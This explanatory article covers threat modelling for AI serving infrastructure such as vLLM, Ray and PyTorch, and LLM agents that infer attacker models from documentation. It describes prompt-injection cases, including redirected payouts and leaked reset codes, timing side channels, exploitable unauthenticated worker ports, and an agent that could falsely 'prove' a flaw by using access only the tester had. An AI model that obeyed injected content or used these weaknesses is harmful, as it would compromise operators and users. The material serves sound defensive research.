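# Threat models for AI and software infrastructure, and how well LLM agents infer them from documentation

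## Threat models, trust boundaries and the software that runs AI

A threat model states what a system protects, from which attackers, and under which assumptions about how people install and run it. Software engineers have drawn up such models for more than 25 years, at first as a private design aid for working out how someone might abuse a product before it shipped. *Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) calls the resulting document the primary engineering record of a design's security analysis. The paper allows various forms, including a formal analysis, an operations guide, or the rules of a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws), since those rules show outsiders which attacks the company cares about.

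The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, defines an asset as something valuable, a threat actor as whoever the threat comes from, and a vulnerability as a weakness that the actor can exploit. An attack is the act of exploiting that weakness.

### The four questions

Much of modern threat modeling follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant formerly at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. *Open and Secure* (Cappos and Vega, 2023), a manual for open-source projects, teaches security analysis with an example that makes these questions concrete. The example is TrashPanda Bank, an invented bank with a vault, tellers and guards but no computers.

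For the bank, answering "What are we working on?" means describing the building, the vault, the counter, who comes in and what they come for. For software, the usual answer is a data flow diagram, which shows the components and the data that moves between them. The word "we" is deliberate. Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that an earlier version said "you", which made security sound like an outsider's job, and that all threat modelling is done from some perspective. The team behind a mobile app and the team behind its servers will give different answers, and both can be right.

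The next question is "What can go wrong?" A robber may walk up to the counter, or an accountant may embezzle. Engineers often work from a checklist such as STRIDE, which stands for spoofing an identity, tampering with data, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends the list to beginners but warns that it does not replace thinking like an attacker. According to the same guidance, a well-written threat includes the actor, the conditions the actor needs, what the actor does and the consequences for the assets. The conditions are the easiest part to leave out, and much of the disagreement over whether a flaw matters is about them.

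The bank can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by installing a better lock, no longer holding cash overnight, insuring against the loss or accepting the risk. A threat model should record accepted risks too, so that readers know which threats the designers chose not to address. Kohnfelder and Shostack give physical access and attacks by administrators as typical examples.

The final question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check that a diagram existed and that the team had found some threats. It now also covers whether the work was worth the effort and whether later tests and incidents reveal fewer problems.

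### Boundaries, surfaces and deployments

A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. The bank's counter is one, so a teller checks a customer's withdrawal slip before acting on it. The vault door is another, because the bank does not trust every teller with the vault. Microsoft's examples from computing include the boundaries between the public internet and a private network, between two containers (isolated packages of running software) and between separate processes on one machine. A call that crosses a trust boundary often needs authentication, which establishes who is calling, and authorisation, which establishes what the caller may do. The receiver may also have to validate the data or refuse it.

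*Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, finds no mention of the term "trust boundary" in the 2002 edition of *Writing Secure Code*, a standard textbook, but a proper definition in the 2003 edition. Microsoft also uses the term "security boundary", which in practice has come to mean a trust boundary that the company has defended robustly for a long time. Drawing a boundary on a diagram is therefore weaker evidence that it is secure than a commitment to fix every hole in it.

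Under the secure-coding guidance of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), whoever deploys the software decides where the trust boundaries lie. A component can follow a policy about what it sends where, but it cannot specify how far anyone should trust it. This makes it hard to recover a threat model from a program's source code alone.

The *attack surface* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For a bank, these points include the doors and windows. Vulnerability researchers tend to use the term more narrowly, for the entry points through which attacker-controlled input reaches the system. Attacker-controlled input is data whose content an attacker can choose and that crosses a trust boundary in a given deployment.

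A deployment configuration is how a system is installed and run: its network exposure, authentication, enabled features, privileges and connected components. Cappos and Vega illustrate the idea without using the term. An auditor of TrashPanda Bank would want to know whether someone could break through the vault's ceiling from the gym above, but the vault's blueprint doesn't show the gym. If the same vault were built under a police station, that part of the attack surface would almost disappear, although the vault itself would be unchanged. Kohnfelder and Shostack note that the same software component likewise receives very different inputs on a private network and on the public internet.

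### The path of a request through AI infrastructure

The software that runs large language models (LLMs), which generate text in reply to a prompt, has many trust boundaries, and most of it is new. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe a class of network-exposed programs that appeared over roughly two years, and note that individuals or small teams with little security expertise often run them. The easiest way to learn the parts is to follow one request.

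Red Hat's *How llm-d routes model inference traffic* (2026) documents a path that requests take through llm-d on Amazon's cloud. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *llm-d* project page, llm-d spreads LLM work across machines under Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on a cluster. A request first reaches a load balancer and then a gateway, a program that receives outside traffic and routes it. The gateway pauses the request and queries a scheduler, which picks one of several running copies of the model server. The gateway then forwards the request to that copy. The scheduler can read the list of servers but not change it, so an intruder who took over the scheduler would not gain the right to reconfigure the cluster by doing so.

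Gateways can also enforce policy. CNCF's *LLMs on Kubernetes Part 1* (2026) argues that a layer in front of the server that runs the model, rather than the server itself, should decide whether a prompt is safe, whether a reply contains secrets and whether the model may use a particular tool. If an operator follows that advice, a check that seems to be missing from the server may be in that layer, and a reviewer who looks only at the server will miss it.

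The inference server sits behind the gateway, where it loads the model and computes replies. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source examples. To save time, these servers process requests from many users in one batch and cache intermediate results, so that a prompt can reuse work already done for another with the same opening. Different users' requests therefore share the memory of a single program. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, treat this sharing as a security boundary in its own right. Their definition of the attacker narrows which flaws count, since it assumes a client who has no special privileges, uses only documented functions, sends only well-formed requests and has no access to the host machine.

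The server's own access control can cover only some of its functions. vLLM's *Security* page explains that the optional API key protects only certain groups of web addresses, which don't include the functions that pause the server or update the model's weights. The maintainers therefore advise operators to put a reverse proxy, or gateway, in front of the server and let through only the functions meant for users.

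Many models are too large for one machine, so the inference server divides the work among worker nodes. In vLLM, the traffic between nodes is insecure by default. Part of it runs over PyTorch Distributed, a communication library that sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. Its developers left out authorisation for performance and intended the library for internal networks. When vLLM uses the cluster software Ray to manage the nodes, vLLM's maintainers treat the whole cluster as a single trust domain, with a trust boundary around the cluster but none between its machines. Anyone who can run code on one part of the cluster is therefore trusted as much as the main server process.

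The server also needs model files. The largest hold the weights, the numbers learned in training, and smaller ones hold settings and the rules for splitting text into units. Operators may add adapters, small files that change a model's behaviour without replacing it. vLLM can load adapters while it runs only if the operator turns the feature on, and its maintainers warn against turning it on where untrusted clients have access.

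Storage holds these files and the caches that make the next start faster. It is easy to overlook because user requests don't seem to touch it. vLLM loads its cache directories without verifying their integrity, and some of the cached formats can execute code, so someone who can write to these directories may be able to run programs with the server's permissions. The maintainers assume the directories are private and expect the operator to guard them as carefully as the installation itself.

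The last component is the agent runtime, the software that carries out actions a model requests, such as opening a file or querying a database. Many runtimes reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server lists each tool with a name, a plain-language description and an input format, and the AI application selects from the list. The runtime acts on text that an outsider may have influenced. For example, vLLM's optional demonstration tools include one that runs model-written Python code inside a container. By default, that container inherits the host's network settings, so the code may be able to reach internal services that outside users can't reach directly.

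Training clusters add machines meant to run researchers' code and change the model itself. They also add tracking services, which hold data and credentials, as Yang and colleagues point out. Model hubs are public libraries where anyone can publish a model for others to download, and Hugging Face is the best known. These hubs bring files from strangers into the part of the system that operators tend to trust most.

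### One program on two networks

Whether a piece of code is judged secure can depend heavily on where it runs. Ray, for example, is an open-source framework for spreading Python programs over many machines, and it is designed to execute whatever code its clients submit. Its maintainers write on the *Security* page that Ray does not differentiate between a tuning experiment and the installation of a rootkit, a kind of hidden malicious software. They require a controlled network and trusted code, and leave isolation to the people who deploy the cluster.

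Suppose a company runs Ray on a private network that only its own researchers can reach. A researcher who submits a job executes code on the cluster, but the company already permits this, so the researcher gains no new access. Now suppose someone connects the same cluster's job service to the internet without authentication. Ray's code is unchanged, but a stranger who started with no access can now execute code on the cluster too.

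The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists this as a "Disputed" vulnerability under *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). (A CVE number is the public identifier of a reported vulnerability.) The entry includes the vendor's reply that the report is irrelevant because Ray is not intended for use outside a strictly controlled network. Ray 2.52.0 later added optional token authentication, which the maintainers describe as an extra layer and not a substitute for isolation. In November 2025 the security company VulnCheck registered a second entry because the tokens were off by default. VulnCheck withdrew it within a week at the request of MITRE, the organisation that heads the CVE numbering scheme. According to the database's notice, *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the entry was withdrawn because it conflicted with the earlier one and did not identify a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security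 model.

That position is consistent on paper, but many people evidently run Ray in a way its documentation forbids. Oligo Security's *ShadowRay 2.0* reports more than 200,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, where the company's earlier research had found only thousands, and renewed attacks since early November 2025. The figure counts exposed servers, which may not have been compromised, and Oligo sells security products. An analyst who models Ray as documented would dismiss the vulnerability report, while one who models Ray as people run it would probably call it critical.

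### Why an LLM agent would read the manual

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works in a loop with tools. The programmer Willison settled on much the same definition in September 2025, writing that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". NIST (2026) describes agent systems more formally, as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that gives it tools and lets it take a range of actions. The AI company Anthropic (2026) told NIST that the term still has no rigorous, settled definition. The short definition is enough for the task of reading documentation, though.

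The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, for instance a search of a project's manual for the word "authentication". The scaffolding runs the search and feeds the result back to the model, whose next output may be a request to open an example configuration file. The loop continues until the model returns an answer, in this case a description of how people are supposed to run the software and where its trust boundaries are. An agent can therefore help draft a threat model, and because it is software, it also needs one.

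The demand for such drafts comes largely from automated searches for vulnerabilities. A search tool can report that data from a network connection reaches a function that executes commands. This may be a serious vulnerability or, as with Ray on a private network, the intended purpose of the product. To tell which, the tool's operators need to know who can open the connection and what that person can already do. Where maintainers have not documented this precisely, someone has to work it out for each project examined. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) uses LLM agents to do this from the official documentation.

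Documentation is useful for inferring threat models even though the source code of many of these projects is public. Kohnfelder and Shostack observe that deriving a complete threat model from code is a major undertaking, if it is possible at all, because designers do not record every choice in the code and it does not contain operating procedures. For example, Ray's source code shows that Ray executes submitted jobs, but whether the submitter is a colleague or a stranger depends on the network, and the deployment guide is often the closest thing to written evidence about who can reach it.

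## Defining the attacker and what counts as a gain

Ray runs any job it receives, so whether a report about Ray describes a vulnerability depends on who sent the job. An attacker definition should specify which senders count as attackers before the report arrives. A fair standard is that two reviewers who apply the definition to the same report reach the same verdict. "A malicious user" fails this standard, because one reviewer may picture a stranger and another a paying customer with an account.

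### Writing a definition that can decide cases

The definition of the attacker must specify their position, knowledge, starting privileges, inputs and limits. Position means which side of each trust boundary the attacker starts on. A client who can reach only the gateway of an inference server has far fewer entry points than someone on the private network that connects the worker nodes.

Threat models usually assume that the attacker knows a lot about the target. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) study personal assistants that run on users' own machines. Because the assistants are open source, they assume the attacker knows the source code and the default configuration, down to log paths and tool names. Analysts make a similar assumption when they use the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (CVSS, 2023), the standard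 scale for rating a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, which is maintained by the US non-profit FIRST. The attacker must still obtain secrets that no amount of reconnaissance would reveal, such as a private key.

Starting privileges are the accounts, credentials and permissions that the attacker holds before the attack. FIRST generally does not count a self-service account as a required privilege if attackers can grant it to themselves as part of the attack, and it treats an unchanged default password much like one built into the product.

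The inputs that the attacker controls need to be classified separately for each deployment, but the limits on the attacker are simpler to state. Pirch and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the hardware and has no direct access to the host or its local files. They also assume that the initial pairing between a user and the assistant is secure, because an attacker who could impersonate a user at that point would trivially defeat every later protection.

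For an inference server behind a gateway, a usable definition of the attacker might be a client on the internet who has read the source code and manuals, holds one ordinary user's API key, and chooses the content of their own requests, but cannot log in to the host, join the workers' network or write to model storage. Under this definition, a prompt that returns part of another customer's conversation is an attack. A doctored cache file that runs code when the server loads it counts as an attack only if the client has some way to put the file there.

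### The definitions in Antiproof

Shakevsky and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published Antiproof in July 2026. The system searches source code for possible vulnerabilities and tries to prove each one by attacking a running copy of the software. The researchers ran it on 50 widely deployed open-source projects, from operating systems to model servers such as vLLM, so their definition of the attacker had to fit very different programs.

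The attacker is defined as "an untrusted actor interacting with the target system across a deployment trust boundary". A deployment trust boundary is part of the installed system rather than the code, so the same program can have one at one company and none at another. LLM agents infer these boundaries from the official documentation.

The attacker controls the inputs that a realistic deployment receives across such a boundary. The paper's examples are network requests, remote procedure calls (messages that one program sends to make another run a procedure) and serialized objects (data structures packed into bytes for storage or transport). This clause excludes bugs that appear only when a test program passes bytes directly to an internal function that no outsider can reach. But "realistic" has no defined threshold, and a deployment can be realistic even if it is contrary to the manual, as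 the many Ray servers exposed to the internet show.

In the same paper, an exploitable vulnerability is a software flaw that gives the attacker a new capability on the deployed system or on a user's machine. The listed examples are code execution, reading a file, writing a file, bypassing authentication and denial of service. Flaws that the attacker cannot reach or that add no capability do not count.

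A flaw can be exploitable without being new. Shakevsky and colleagues class a vulnerability as known if it has a CVE number or if an official advisory or the project's documentation explicitly acknowledges it.

The definition does not list the attacker's starting privileges; Antiproof sets them separately for each report. One agent must confirm that an attacker with the privileges in the report can reach the affected component. The agent that writes the attack may use only the credentials supplied to it and may not guess others. This is flexible, but if a report is wrong about who the attacker is, the test will have the same error.

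### The new-capability test

Shakevsky and colleagues state their test in words. The notation below is an addition and does not come from their paper. Let D be a deployment and *a* an actor. K₀ is the set of capabilities that *a* has in D without using the flaw, and K₁ is the set that *a* has after the attack. Then:

**A flaw is exploitable by *a* in D if *a* can reach it in D and K₁ contains something that K₀ lacks.**

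In symbols, the second condition is K₁ ∖ K₀ ≠ ∅. Suppose a model server lets logged-in users download their own results, and a flaw in the download function lets the caller read any file that the server process can read. Three people face the same flaw:

| Actor | K₀ | Can reach the flaw? | What K₁ adds | Exploitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | View the login page | No, the function requires a login | Nothing | No |
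| Authenticated user | Send prompts and download own results | Yes | Reading other users' results and the server's settings | Yes |
| Administrator with full control of the host | Read and change every file on the host | Yes | Nothing | No |

The verdicts hold only for this D. If the operator switches off the login requirement, the anonymous user can reach the function, so anyone can exploit the flaw. The verdict for the administrator can change too. On a hosted service, an "administrator" may be a customer who manages accounts through a web page and has no access to the host, so reading the server's files would be a gain. It is therefore more reliable to define an attacker by a list of capabilities than by a job title.

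K₀ must include everything the actor could do by permitted means, even if they have never done it. An administrator who may run programs on the host can use one to read files, even if the manual doesn't mention a right to read them. Without this rule, almost any flaw would seem to give an administrator a new capability.

Antiproof's automatic check covers only part of the test. For file reading, a small trusted program places a random secret in a file on the target and accepts the attack only if the attacking agent returns the secret. This is good evidence that K₁ includes reading the file, but not that K₀ lacked it. If someone mistakenly set up the test environment with an administrator's credentials, the agent would still return the secret, and the check would accept a proof that demonstrated no gain. The researchers would have to catch such an error when they review each test environment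 by hand.

### Whose capability, and how much of it

Agents complicate what counts as a gain because they hold powers that the attacker does not. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) assumes an adversary who controls content the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket, but cannot change the agent's framework, tools or policy. The paper also places the language model outside the trust boundary, as an untrusted reader of text.

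Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the problem with a simulated payment system. A fixed model output contained a request to replace a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain, a framework for building agents, carried out the request under its default settings, while a separate policy check on the account number blocked the identical request. A reviewer who listed the agent's capabilities would find no change, because the agent could already update payout accounts. But the attacker, who could previously only send text, gained the ability to redirect money. K₀ and K₁ must therefore describe the attacker, not the program the attacker manipulates.

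Researchers choose different places to draw the line between content and code. Pirch and colleagues let their attacker supply a skill, an add-on that can include its own programs. They tested, among other things, whether a malicious skill could read another skill's private log. An adversary limited to content could not have installed the skill, so this weakness would fall outside Mellafe Zuvic's definition. All four assistants in the study had at least one high-severity weakness. The attacker had no direct access to the host, so these weaknesses are harder to dismiss than if the attacker had started with a shell.

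Dongol (2026) treats K₀ more formally in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a model reads. Dongol compares a real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. A leak counts against the real agent only if the reference agent does not also have it.

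Suppose Alice has authorised an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker emails it the instruction "send your calendar", and it obeys. The attacker has gained nothing, because an honest meeting request would have produced the same reply. If a hidden instruction also makes the assistant send a private reset code, the attacker has gained something, because no email would make the reference agent reveal the code. In the notation above, K₀ already contained the calendar but not the reset code.

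More exactly, the agent is secure if, whenever an attacker can use injection to tell apart two values of the secret data, some input to the reference agent would also let the attacker tell them apart. Dongol points out a weakness in this definition. If the reference agent accepts one guess at a secret and replies whether it is right, an agent that reveals the whole secret under injection still counts as secure, because for any two possible secrets there is a guess that tells them apart. Yet the attacker has gone from testing one guess to knowing the secret. Reviewers can make the same mistake by writing capabilities too loosely. Revealing the secret counts as a gain if K₀ includes only "test one guess per request", but not if it includes "learn about the secret".

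### Other ways to fix the attacker

Dongol also sorts attackers along three axes. Observation covers what the attacker sees, which may be the messages that arrive, their timing, or also the requests that the monitor refuses. Control covers the attacker's choice of which content the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it. Injection covers what an obeyed instruction can do, from making a single tool call to running a whole program. In designs that keep untrusted text away from the planning model, an obeyed instruction may only corrupt an answer.

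Whether an agent is secure can depend solely on what the attacker can observe. Suppose Alice must approve the exact text of each reply, and an injected instruction makes the agent try to send a private value instead. The monitor allows this only if the private value equals the approved text. Either way, the attacker receives one message with the approved text. But when the two match, the message arrives one step earlier, so an attacker who can time replies learns whether they match. Dongol proves the agent secure against an attacker who sees only the messages and insecure against one who also sees the timing.

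The axes cover only leaks. Dongol's scope excludes injections that make an agent act without revealing anything, so the redirected payout needs the broader new-capability test. Whether the theorems hold also depends on the deployment. For example, they assume that the attacker cannot write to trusted sources, which is false if a trusted calendar accepts invitations from outsiders.

A tester may have access that the attacker lacks. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that audits AI agents with full access to their source code. The auditor uses that access to find a path for the attack, but the attacking agent must work from a separate container, using only the interface an attacker would have, and may not read or alter protected data directly. A program outside both agents decides whether the attack succeeded. Without this separation, an LLM agent could "prove"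 a vulnerability by using access that only the tester had.

CVSS gives a much coarser description. Its Attack Vector metric records whether the attacker can attack over a network or needs an adjacent network, local access or physical access to the device. Privileges Required has the values None, Low (roughly an ordinary user's rights) and High (significant control, such as an administrator's). These metrics give little information about which inputs the attacker controls or what the attacker cannot do, so they cannot replace a written definition.

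However, CVSS agrees closely with Antiproof on what counts as a gain. FIRST instructs analysts to score only the increase in access or other negative outcome that results from the attack. If an attacker starts with read access and ends with read and write access, only the damage to integrity counts. But analysts rate the size of a gain by the final state, not the difference. Going from partial to complete access to confidential data therefore gets the same confidentiality rating as going from no access to complete access.

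### Insiders and chained flaws

An insider is an actor with a large K₀. An engineer who uses a flaw to read colleagues' private results has gained a capability, just as any other authenticated user would have. An administrator who copies a database they may already read has gained no capability, even if the copying causes great harm. In that case, the company needs audit logs or narrower permissions, and a software patch would not help.

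Microsoft applies similar reasoning to Windows. Under its published servicing criteria, engineers consider whether a flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to justify an update. Microsoft counts the line between an ordinary user's programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system, as a security boundary, but not the line between an administrator and the kernel, because Windows already trusts administrators with control of the kernel. vLLM's maintainers similarly treat a whole Ray cluster as one trust domain, so a company that gives rival teams different machines in one cluster is relying on a boundary that the maintainers do not promise to defend.

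For chained flaws, the analyst must run the test more than once, using the K₁ of one step as the K₀ of the next. In an example from FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) for CVSS version 3.1, one flaw lets a remote stranger run code with limited effect if a local user cooperates. Another lets a local user with few privileges take over the system. Together they let the stranger take over the system. The analyst may score the chain with the entry conditions of the remote flaw and the impact of the local one, but should still list each flaw with its own score.

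Each link needs evidence, so knowing a password counts as controlling an account only when the attacker is known to have somewhere to use it. The same guide compares two flaws that both reveal the main administrator's password. When a remote stranger obtains it from a web server, the score is 7.5 and covers only confidentiality, because the analyst does not know whether the stranger can use it anywhere. When a local user obtains it, the score is 7.8 and covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, because that user can log in again as the administrator.

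Antiproof's proofs of exploitability may likewise combine several vulnerabilities, and they must work from start to finish. This guards against chains that include a step only assumed to work. However, some real bugs, such as one that reads a single byte beyond its permitted memory, may never get a proof on their own. Shakevsky and colleagues note that a rejected proof shows only that one attempt failed.

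### Denial of service

The definition is harder to apply to stopping a service than to reading a file, because every client of a model server can already slow it down a little by sending ordinary requests. K₀ therefore includes some power over availability, and the attacker gains only if the flaw gives them clearly more.

Antiproof accepts a denial-of-service attack if the target crashes, stops passing its health check or fails to finish before a time limit. These signs are easy to check automatically, but they do not measure how much other users suffer. A server that crashes once and restarts within a second could qualify. CVSS analysts use a finer scale, rating the impact as high if the attacker can deny access completely for as long as the attack lasts or longer, or if a partial loss has direct and serious consequences. They rate it as low if performance drops or service is interrupted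 without such consequences. A small memory leak can still count as high if repeated attacks eventually make the service unavailable.

A usable definition therefore needs a threshold, such as "one client, within the documented rate limit, can make the service unavailable to others". It should also say whose service stops, because a user who crashes a program running only for themselves gains nothing they couldn't get by closing it.

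### The operator who misconfigures the system

An operator who exposes a private service to the internet changes the deployment D, which a stranger may then attack. The operator is not usually the attacker. The test has to be applied to a specific deployment, because it can give opposite answers for the deployment the manual describes and the one in use, as it does for Ray.

CVSS has changed its wording on attacks that need a particular configuration. Under FIRST's 2019 guide, analysts score the software as if it were in that configuration, provided the configuration is reasonable. Deliberately disabling security features is unreasonable, as is using a non-default setting that the vendor explicitly says nobody should use. The 2023 specification omits the reasonableness condition. An analyst could decline to score a deployment that contradicts the manual under the 2019 guide, but has less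 support for doing so under the 2023 specification.

The CVSS version 4.0 specification explicitly says that a specific configuration should not affect the base score. Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* contradicts this, saying that a flaw that needs a specific non-default configuration has higher attack requirements in version 4.0 and so a lower score. That reading is understandable, since FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes Attack Requirements as the prerequisite conditions that make an attack possible. The specification's examples of attack requirements are winning a race between two operations and getting into the network path between victim and server.

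Operators can correct the score for their own systems. On an isolated network, they may lower the Attack Vector from Network to Adjacent. If their installation gives everyone administrative rights without a login, they may change Privileges Required from High to None, which raises the score. These adjustments make the score depend on D again, although it was meant to hold across deployments.

NIST Interagency Report 7864 distinguishes software flaws from the misuse of features and from security configuration issues. Unlike a software flaw, which benefits no one, a feature open to misuse exists because somebody wanted it. Ray's ability to run submitted code is a feature. Antiproof's definition requires a software flaw, so a strict reader could exclude an exposed Ray server even though the stranger clearly gains from it. Shakevsky and colleagues do not exclude Ray on these grounds. They cite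 the attacks on it as a case in which maintainers may dispute a vulnerability while attackers exploit it, and they accept that Antiproof may report exploitable vulnerabilities outside a project's own threat model.

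## Deciding which inputs the attacker controls

An analyst may define the attacker as a customer who chooses the content of their own requests. But an inference server also reads model files, settings, documents and messages from other machines, and the analyst has to decide whether an attacker could have written each of these. The analyst can't determine this from the source code, so they have to decide again for every deployment.

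### Four steps for each input

The procedure is short:

1. List every piece of data the system reads, including data it fetches for itself.
2. Name everyone who can write that data in this deployment, directly or through another program.
3. Mark the trust boundary that the data crosses on its way in.
4. Find the code that the data reaches.

A chat request can contain a link to an image, which vLLM can download and pass to the model. The client controls the link, but whoever runs the website controls the image. The link crosses the boundary at the gateway, while the image arrives over a connection that the server opened, so an analyst who lists only the server's open ports will miss the image. The two inputs also pose different risks, because the download code processes the link and the decoder processes the image. vLLM's maintainers warn that a link may point to an internal service that outsiders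 can't reach, and that a small compressed file may expand to gigabytes in memory. Operators can restrict downloads to named domains, and by default the server rejects any download above 256 MB.

The second step takes the most care, because people can write data indirectly. If a program copies part of a request into a settings file, the sender of the request has written that part of the file. When analysts mark an input as attacker-controlled, they should also mark any data that programs derive from it, and repeat this until they find nothing new to mark. A marked input may still be harmless, since the mark means only that a flaw in the code that processes it deserves the new-capability test.

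### One server in three places

Suppose an operator divides a model between two worker nodes running vLLM and attaches an assistant that can look up documents.

In deployment (a), a developer runs both nodes as separate processes on a laptop that sometimes joins a café's Wi-Fi. Only programs on the laptop can call the API. The developer tries models that strangers uploaded to a public hub, and the assistant reads the open web. The attacker is anyone except the developer.

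In deployment (b), a company runs the nodes on two machines in a private cluster, and the attacker is any employee who is not an administrator. Staff send prompts through a gateway, but only administrators can reach the network between the nodes. Administrators load models from a store of reviewed files, and only they can edit the manuals the assistant searches.

In deployment (c), the nodes serve paying customers of a public service, who all share the same server. The attacker is one of these customers. Customers may upload adapters and documents, and the model can run code in a container.

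The table shows whether the attacker controls each input:

| Input | (a) Laptop | (b) Private cluster | (c) Public service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of API requests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Timing of requests relative to other users' | No, there is one user | Yes | Yes |
| Messages between worker nodes | Yes, from the café's Wi-Fi | No | Yes, if the code container can reach the nodes' network |
| Model files, with their bundled code and settings | Yes, the publisher writes them | No | Yes, for uploaded adapters |
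| Retrieved documents and tool outputs | Yes, website owners write them | No | Yes |
| The operator's own settings and environment variables | No | No | No, unless a program fills them with customers' data |

The table has no separate row for serialized objects because they are a format, which may arrive in a worker's message, a model file or a cache. Anyone who can write that message, file or cache can also write the object inside it.

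The verdicts for the laptop and the private cluster differ in every row except the last. Ranking deployments from safe to dangerous and carrying over verdicts from the "safer" one is therefore a mistake. The laptop has no hostile API users, but its owner runs files from strangers while connected to untrusted networks.

### What a request contains, and when it arrives

Customers of a public service control their entire requests, and it is easy to overlook how much a request contains besides the prompt. In vLLM, one request parameter sets how many separate answers the server should generate. Its default maximum is 16,384, and the maintainers suggest a maximum of 64 or 128 for public services. Clients can also send numerical data in a compact form and specify its full size. They can specify hundreds of gigabytes in a few hundred bytes, so vLLM checks the size before it reserves the memory.

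A client can also choose the name under which the server caches an image. vLLM's maintainers warn that if two callers use the same name for different images, the server uses whichever image arrived first for both. On the laptop, this is at worst a bug in the developer's own program. On a shared server, a caller who deliberately reuses another caller's image name receives output based on that caller's image, so even the cache name is an attacker-controlled input there.

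An attacker can also control the timing of requests. Inspecting requests one at a time would miss this kind of attack, because each request is valid. Zhao and colleagues tested vLLM and SGLang with timed sequences of valid requests, varying when requests overlapped and when clients cancelled them. They found 15 potential vulnerabilities, and the developers have confirmed 10 of them. In one case on vLLM, a client's requests multiplied other users' wait for the first piece of an answer by 1,361 and then stalled those users completely.

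In the private cluster, response timing is a security problem if colleagues must not know each other's prompts. vLLM answers faster when it has already processed the opening of a prompt, so a user can guess a text and test whether someone else recently sent it. The maintainers advise operators with several tenants (customers or groups who must not see each other's data) to attach a secret value to each tenant's requests, which keeps their cached work separate, but consider this unnecessary for a single tenant. A company could count as one tenant or many, regardless of how many machines it uses.

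vLLM's API key is also weak evidence about who writes requests. Besides the control functions already described, the key leaves open an address that offers the same text generation as the protected ones. If staff could reach the server without going through the gateway, the analyst would have to count everyone on that network as a possible author of requests, with or without a key.

### Messages between worker nodes

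PyTorch's developers assume that only trusted machines can reach the worker nodes. PyTorch's distributed features don't check who is connecting, so anybody with access to the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started PyTorch. The *Security Policy* shipped with version 2.6.0 does not count this as a vulnerability. Under this policy, a worker's message is trusted input, and executing it is intended behavior.

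Vulnerability databases partly reflect this view. Tenable's *CVE-2024-48063* page covers a report that PyTorch runs code from a serialized object sent by another machine, and notes that several parties dispute the report because the behaviour is intended. GitLab's *PyTorch* advisory list marks a similar report as withdrawn because it describes "known functionality".

The other reading starts from the ports that are actually open. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, concerns a vLLM service that moves cached data between machines. The operator could give the service a private network address, and vLLM's developers intended it to listen only there, but PyTorch listened on every network interface by default, whatever address the operator gave. Anyone who could reach the port could take control of the server. Unlike the exposed Ray servers, a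 vLLM server could be exposed this way even if its operator followed the manual.

vLLM's maintainers still warn that PyTorch may open such a port even when vLLM runs on a single machine, and they recommend a firewall that blocks everything except the API. This is why the laptop gets a "yes" for worker messages. The developer has closed the API to outsiders, but without a firewall the café's other customers may be able to reach the port between the two processes.

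Maintainers sometimes accept that a flaw exists and rely on the network to contain it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* describes a way to run code on vLLM's secondary machines when an older version of its engine spreads a model across several hosts. Its severity score is 8.0 out of 10, for an attacker on an adjacent network. The maintainers decided not to fix it because the engine was already off by default, the repair was invasive, and they did not expect many people to use this setup. They told those who did to secure the network. Nobody can check how many people use the setup by reading the code.

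A reasonable rule is to treat a worker port as private only if something outside the program, such as a firewall or a separate network, keeps attackers away from it, and someone has tested that protection from the attacker's position. The private cluster can meet both conditions. On the public service, the gateway stops customers from connecting to the nodes, but a customer who can influence model-written code may still be able to write worker messages. vLLM's maintainers name PyTorch's internal ports among the services that such code might attack from inside its container.

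In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the serving framework itself as untrusted, because an attacker may have taken it over through some other flaw. They altered a vulnerable copy of vLLM so that it reused one user's stored state for everyone. When test users Alice and Bob each introduced themselves, both received a reply addressed to Alice. Their defense puts a small trusted monitor between the framework and the GPU. Every instruction vLLM sends to the GPU is then an attacker-controlled input to the monitor. The defense reduced throughput by 4 to 10.7 percent, and it doesn't cover timing leaks or denial of service.

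### Model files as data or as programs

People who treat a model file as data expect its publisher to influence only the model's answers, so they consider a loader vulnerable if it runs the publisher's code. Others treat the file as a program and think the operator chose to run that code, so the publisher gained nothing that the operator hadn't already granted. The maintainers of PyTorch and TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, write that models are programs. The maintainers of Apache Spark, a system for processing large datasets, compare loading an untrusted model to running a program downloaded from the internet.

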